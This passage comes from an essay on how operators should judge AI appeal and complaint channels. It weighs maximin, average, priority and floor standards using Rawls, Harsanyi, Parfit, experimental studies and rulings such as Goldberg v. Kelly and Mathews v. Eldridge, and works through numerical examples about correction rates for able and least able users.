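The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a different conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi asks the reader to choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst possible result of taking the flight is death, so maximin favours the dull job, however small the risk of a crash and however much better the Chicago job is.

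The same problem can arise with a complaint channel. Suppose an operator closes its online form and makes everybody complain by phone to a trained helper. The helper enables slightly more of the least able users to complete a complaint, so that group's correction rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. But the queue is so long that many able users give up, and their rate falls from 24% to 12%. If errors harm 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are the least able, that group gets 11 corrections instead of 10, while able users get 1,080 instead of 2,160. Under maximin evaluation, the phone line is better, even though able users lose 1,080 corrections and the least able gain one.

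Harsanyi argues that anyone who follows maximin behaves as if the worst outcome were almost certain. The example shows how certain. Let q be a person's chance of belonging to the least able group. If she wants the best chance of a correction, she will choose the phone line only when

0.001 × q > 0.12 × (1 − q)

This is true only if q is above 99.2%. In the example, q is 10%.

Rawls had anticipated extreme cases like this and replied that the difference principle wasn't meant for such abstract possibilities. He thought that in a society that already guaranteed equal liberties and fair opportunities, tiny gains for the worst-off wouldn't depend on enormous losses for others. That may be right for a whole society, but an operator comparing two designs may well face a choice like the phone line.

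Harsanyi used the example of a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two people with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two. In a 1974 paper, which Harsanyi quotes, Rawls wrote that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi replies that a government allocating scarce medical care among several hundred thousand patients faces the same choice, and asks at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change. This seems a fair reply to the appeal to scale, but it doesn't answer a Rawlsian who thinks that basic institutions are special because people can't opt out of them. Some AI channels belong to institutions of that kind.

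Behind Harsanyi's version of the veil, each person assumes an equal chance of being anyone in society and chooses the arrangement with the best expected result, which is the one with the highest average utility, or well-being. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement over probabilities reflects different moral ideals. Harsanyi's equal chances express impersonality, which means adding up everyone's interests without regard to whose they are. Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity between people who have to live under the same rules. If Moehler is right, the phone line example can't refute Rawls by mathematics alone, but it still shows how much an operator must be willing to give up if it adopts maximin for its channel.

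Harsanyi's argument doesn't directly support average-case evaluation either, because it concerns well-being rather than the number of corrections. In the worked example at the start, Redesign X produced about 43 extra corrections for able users, and Redesign Y produced about 9 for the least able. If a correction does five times as much good for the least able users, the two redesigns do about equal good. If it does ten times as much, Harsanyi's argument favors Y. The difference could be that large when able users are mostly disputing late fees and the least able are disputing the loss of their only income. An operator that reports its average correction rate as a measure of the good it does assumes that all corrections matter equally.

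Harsanyi admits that attempts to compare how much different people gain often go wrong. He therefore allows that maximin, which requires less detailed knowledge of those gains, can be a useful approximation in practical fields such as taxation. An operator that knows very little about how much its errors harm people might use maximin in the same way, as long as it checks for cases like the phone line.

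### Priority without equality

On what Parfit calls the Priority View, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh a small benefit to worse-off people. Parfit reads Rawls's difference principle as an extreme version of this view, in which the worst-off have absolute priority.

The Priority View differs from a belief in equality. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a correction for a woman who has lost her only income matters because of how badly off she is, and it would matter just as much if able users did no better than her.

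Somebody who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to care about the gap as well, which leads to the levelling-down objection. On this view, removing inequality must be good in one way, even when it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Parfit's example is blinding everyone who can see, which would create equality without helping anyone who is blind. Most people who believe in equality would say this is wrong overall, but Parfit objects that they still have to call it better in one respect. In a later article, Parfit (2012) adds that their overall verdict doesn't answer the objection, because a theory can also be wrong about what makes an outcome better or worse.

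Parfit thinks the levelling down objection has great force but isn't decisive. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind would be better in one respect than a world where only some people are, and argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection can be resisted.

The table applies these ideas to five designs. In the last, pure levelling down, the operator makes the channel so bad for able users that their correction rate also falls to 1%. The priority score is the number of corrections per 1,000 people harmed, counting each correction for the least able users ten times. The weight of ten is only an illustration.

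| Design | Able / least able | Average | Lowest rate | Gap | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 24% / 1% | 21.7% | 1% | 23 points | 226 |
| Redesign X | 28.8% / 1% | 26.0% | 1% | 27.8 points | 269 |
| Redesign Y | 24% / 9.6% | 22.6% | 9.6% | 14.4 points | 312 |
| Phone line | 12% / 1.1% | 10.9% | 1.1% | 10.9 points | 119 |
| Levelled down | 1% / 1% | 1.0% | 1% | 0 points | 19 |

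The levelling-down objection applies to an operator that scores its channel by the gap between groups, because the levelled-down channel gets a perfect score. It doesn't apply to maximin, which gives that channel the same score as the current one, so the change doesn't count as an improvement. But it doesn't count as a loss either, even though able users lose almost all their corrections. Rawls proposed breaking such ties by comparing the next-worst-off group. With only two groups, that means comparing the able users, which would favour the current channel. Parfit takes maximin with this tie-break to be Rawls's true view.

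The phone line is a real problem for maximin, and the tie-breaker doesn't help, because the least able users do gain slightly. An operator that used the Priority View would reject the phone line unless it gave the least able users' corrections more than 1,080 times the weight of other people's. It would choose Y over X if it gave them more than about five times the weight. An operator can therefore use the Priority View to justify spending money on the least able users without accepting Harsanyi's worst cases.

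A floor rule also rejects the phone line in most cases, but it can give a bad result when a channel's rate is close to the floor. If the operator requires a correction rate of at least 1.05%, the current channel fails, the phone line passes, and the operator gives up 1,080 corrections to gain one. The Priority View has no such jump, but it doesn't specify how much extra weight to give worse-off users, and Parfit says that people have to use their judgement.

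The Priority View also leaves open who counts as worse off. Parfit distinguishes people whose lives are worse as a whole, people who are worse off at the moment, and people whose needs are more urgent. The wealthy widow with the frozen account may have an urgent need although her life has gone well. To apply the view, an operator would need to know more about its users than how often they get corrections.

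### What people choose when they don't know their place

Rawls and Harsanyi each worked out in theory what people would choose behind the veil. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested the question in 98 experiments with groups of five students at four universities in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the basic version, the students studied four principles for distributing income and had to pass a test on them. They practised with choices that earned them small sums, then discussed which principle the group should adopt. They could propose other principles, and any decision had to be unanimous in a secret ballot.

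The choice affected the students' pay. Once a group agreed on a principle, the researchers picked an income distribution that fitted it and randomly assigned each student to an income class. A student who argued for the highest average could end up with the lowest income. If the group couldn't agree, the researchers picked a distribution at random.

In one of the practice problems, household incomes ran from $15,000 to $21,000 in the first distribution and from $14,000 to $31,000 in the second. Under maximin, the first is better because its lowest income is $1,000 higher. If the five income classes were the same size, the average income would be $18,200 in the first and $21,200 in the second, so following maximin would lower the average income by $3,000.

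Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose maximin and ten chose the highest average. About 78% chose a floor rule, which maximizes the average once everyone has a minimum income. The result was similar in all three countries, and it held when the researchers lowered the worst payoffs and when they gave students $40 at the start and had them choose how to divide losses. Both changes should have made students more anxious about coming last. Seven Polish groups failed to agree, but they had to vote after five minutes, while other groups could keep talking.

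The students wanted to protect people from destitution without removing the incentive to work. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare's comparison with insurance. People insure their houses because losing one they couldn't afford to replace would be a calamity. It doesn't follow that they should give up large gains to make a bearable worst case slightly better.

Groups that agreed on a floor set it at different heights. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, a little above the $10,000 poverty line the researchers used, and $19,700 in Poland. An operator could cite these experiments to support having a floor, but not to justify a particular height.

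An income floor also guarantees more than a floor under a correction rate. Everyone in the students' imaginary society would receive the minimum income, but a channel with a 5% floor could leave up to 95% of the people harmed in some group with no correction. People who voted for an income floor might therefore want a much higher minimum here, or a different safeguard.

A more recent set of experiments seems to favour Rawls. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes five online studies about an imaginary AI assistant, with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant harvested trees for money in a group of four, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies participants thought they were people. Participants chose whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged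 member or collect as many trees as possible by helping members who already had good fields. Some participants knew which field they had, and others chose before finding out.

The odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil in the first study, and 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. The veil had no significant effect in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. People apparently needed to see the choice described in words for the veil to affect their decision.

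Participants who chose behind the veil to help the disadvantaged also tended to stand by that choice. Afterwards, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some of those who had helped the disadvantaged now had a good field and would have earned more by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil and now had a poor field, only 29% kept theirs.

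Weidinger and colleagues attribute these results to concern for fairness, because participants who mentioned fairness when explaining their decision were much more likely to have helped the disadvantaged. Attitudes to risk predicted the choice far less well. But participants explained their decisions only after making them, so some may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons.

These results conflict less with the students' choices than they seem to. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, so anyone who wanted to guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximize the total harvest had to pick the principle closer to that view. They suggest testing such combinations. The assistant also added trees to what people already had, so helping the disadvantaged never meant taking trees from anyone. An operator that adopts the phone line takes corrections away from able users,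 and neither experiment shows that people would approve of that.

### Two standards in American law

The US Supreme Court has used both standards to decide what kind of hearing the government owes people before it stops their benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York residents challenged how officials cut off their welfare payments. The city sent a letter at least seven days in advance, and the recipient could then request a review by a more senior official and send in a written statement. Recipients could get an in-person hearing only after the payments had stopped.

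The Court ruled by five votes to three that recipients must be able to speak to the decision-maker before losing their income. Justice William Brennan wrote that an opportunity to be heard must be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". Most welfare recipients lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't afford professional help, so a written statement was unrealistic. They also couldn't wait for a later hearing, because they might have nothing to live on in the meantime. The government had to let recipients bring a lawyer but didn't have to provide one.

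Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that the ruling could hurt the people it was meant to help. If stopping payments became slow and expensive, he argued, officials would investigate applicants exhaustively before paying them anything. This resembles Harsanyi's concern that protecting one group can impose larger losses on others, except that here the others are also poor.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court heard a case about disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote that he no longer seemed to be disabled and invited him to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough information. The agency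 stopped his payments, and he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing before they ended.

Eldridge lost by six votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion set out three things to weigh: what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to lead to a mistake and how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. He said to judge the risk of error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Disability decisions relied mostly on doctors' reports, so Powell thought that speaking in person would add less than it did in welfare cases. The benefits also didn't depend on financial need, and someone who lost them could apply for welfare.

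Brennan, now in dissent, pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that the family had been sleeping in one bed. A judgement based on the generality of cases can miss a case like this.

The Court also had trouble measuring how often the agency was wrong. The two sides proposed figures ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%. The lower figure is the share of all decisions that were overturned, and the higher is the share overturned among denials taken to a further appeal. As with KFF's figures on health insurance, neither is the true error rate.

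*Mathews* is close to average-case evaluation, although it also weighs costs and the size of the loss. In *Goldberg*, Brennan asked what most welfare recipients could do, not what the least able could do, so the ruling is further from maximin than it first appears. A recipient too anxious to speak at a hearing would have gained little from it. The Court adapted the procedure to the typical member of a disadvantaged group, and an operator that followed its example would still have to find out who did badly within that group.

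Powell thought a written procedure was good enough partly because the local Social Security office could help people with the questionnaire. Deshpande and Li studied the closure of such offices, and their results suggest that a procedure that is fair to most people can become less fair even if its rules stay the same.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in the *University of Chicago Law Review* in 1976 that the Court in *Mathews* had treated procedure almost entirely as a way to reduce errors at a reasonable cost and had neglected other values, such as dignity and equality. The three factors also have no common unit, so a judge has to rely on intuition to weigh, say, an unheard claimant against a million dollars in administrative costs.

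Part of this criticism also applies to maximin evaluation. The correction rate measures only whether people get errors corrected. It counts a man who gets a careful hearing but loses the same as one whose letter nobody opens. An operator could raise its lowest correction rate by paying off the least able users without listening to them. Mashaw's argument suggests that it would still owe them something.

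### Consumers, children and vulnerable customers

European consumer law uses the average consumer as its standard, with an exception for vulnerable groups. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices that are likely to distort the decisions of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. Judges ask how such a person would typically react, rather than relying on a survey. The directive also covers what a company does after a sale, so it can apply to a complaints process.

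A company can pass this test and still break the law. The benchmark becomes the average member of a particular group if a practice is likely to distort only that group's decisions, the group is clearly identifiable and especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the company could reasonably have foreseen this. Suppose a shop's refund chatbot works well for most customers but regularly leads elderly ones to accept a voucher when they are entitled to cash. The shop can't defend the chatbot by showing that it doesn't mislead the average customer.

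As in *Goldberg*, the law shifts the standard to the average member of a more vulnerable group. The condition about foreseeing the harm is also a problem, because a company that never checks how its elderly customers fare may claim it had no way of knowing. Regular testing by group would make that claim much harder to believe.

The directive also bans a few practices outright, whoever they affect. For example, an insurer may not try to discourage claims by demanding irrelevant documents or systematically ignoring letters. Nobody has to prove that an average or vulnerable customer would have given up. Such bans are simpler to enforce than either benchmark, but they cover only the obstacles that legislators anticipated.

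Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks, search engines and other services where users share content to have a complaints procedure that is "easy to use (including by children)". A company must therefore do more than show that its procedure suits a typical adult. The company must also let certain people report content on somebody else's behalf, including a child's parent and an adult who helps another adult use the service. This could help people who would struggle to file a report alone.

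The act comes closer to maximin than the EU directive does, because one procedure has to work for everyone from a child to a lawyer. But it requires only that the procedure be easy, and sets no correction rate. A child might find the form simple but not recognize that something has gone wrong, or might lose because nobody understands the complaint. Children also aren't necessarily the least able users. A 15-year-old who spends hours a day on a social network may find its reporting tool faster than her grandfather can.

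The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in its 2021 guidance that firms should aim to give vulnerable customers outcomes as good as everyone else's. It defines vulnerable customers as people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take enough care. The causes it lists are poor health, life events such as bereavement, a limited ability to withstand financial shocks, and low knowledge or skill. Since 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others.

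By this definition, 53% of British adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in the FCA's October 2020 survey. A bank that reported a single figure for all its vulnerable customers would be describing something close to its average customer, and could easily overlook the few who can't use its complaints process at all.

The guidance also sets a standard of equal outcomes. If a bank's able customers have a correction rate of 24% and its vulnerable customers have a rate of 10%, the bank fails that standard, even if no other design could raise the 10%. Under a literal reading, the bank could comply by making the process worse for everyone else, which is the levelling-down objection. In practice, the FCA's other rules prevent this because they require good outcomes for all retail customers. An evaluator that applied an equal-outcomes standard to an AI channel would need a similar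 safeguard.

### When the channel is the main protection

One argument for letting the least able users set the standard is specific to channels. Operators often defend an imperfect system by pointing out that people can appeal. A housing authority may admit that its model wrongly refuses some applicants but call this acceptable because a human will review any case on request. In the worked example, that defence holds for 24% of able users and 1% of the least able. If the authority has no other way to find its mistakes, it has offered the least able users almost nothing in return for accepting the risk of error.

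Gabriel's account of public justification supports this argument. When an AI system is part of a major institution, its operator should be able to justify it to the people it affects, in terms they could accept despite their different beliefs. Telling people who can't appeal that most others can is a weak justification.

Someone who prefers the average can reply that able users aren't well protected either. Of the 1,000 people harmed in the example, 783 get no correction, and 684 of those are able users. If lack of protection is the problem, the operator could reduce it most by improving the channel for able users. This is a good argument against ignoring them. But some of them could have appealed and decided not to, while many of the least able never had a realistic chance. The authority can more fairly say that it offered protection to those who chose not to appeal.

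The argument also supports giving people some minimum protection better than it supports having the operator use maximin. Raising the least able users' correction rate from 1.0% to 1.1% leaves them almost as exposed as before, so it can't justify halving the rate for everyone else. Audits can also provide this protection. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), Mashaw argued that hearings alone couldn't make welfare decisions accurate and that agencies should systematically check the quality of their own work.

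The other protection available to people helps explain why the Supreme Court treated *Goldberg* and *Mathews* differently. Welfare was the last resort for the people in *Goldberg*, so a mistake could leave them with nothing while they waited. In *Mathews*, Powell could point to other benefits, medical records and help from a local office. Brennan's account of Eldridge's family suggests the Court overestimated this protection, but it was right to ask what else people could rely on.

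Some errors can be corrected only through an appeal channel. When only the applicant knows that her file is wrong, neither auditors nor more able users can correct the mistake for her, so her application will stay refused if she can't use the channel.
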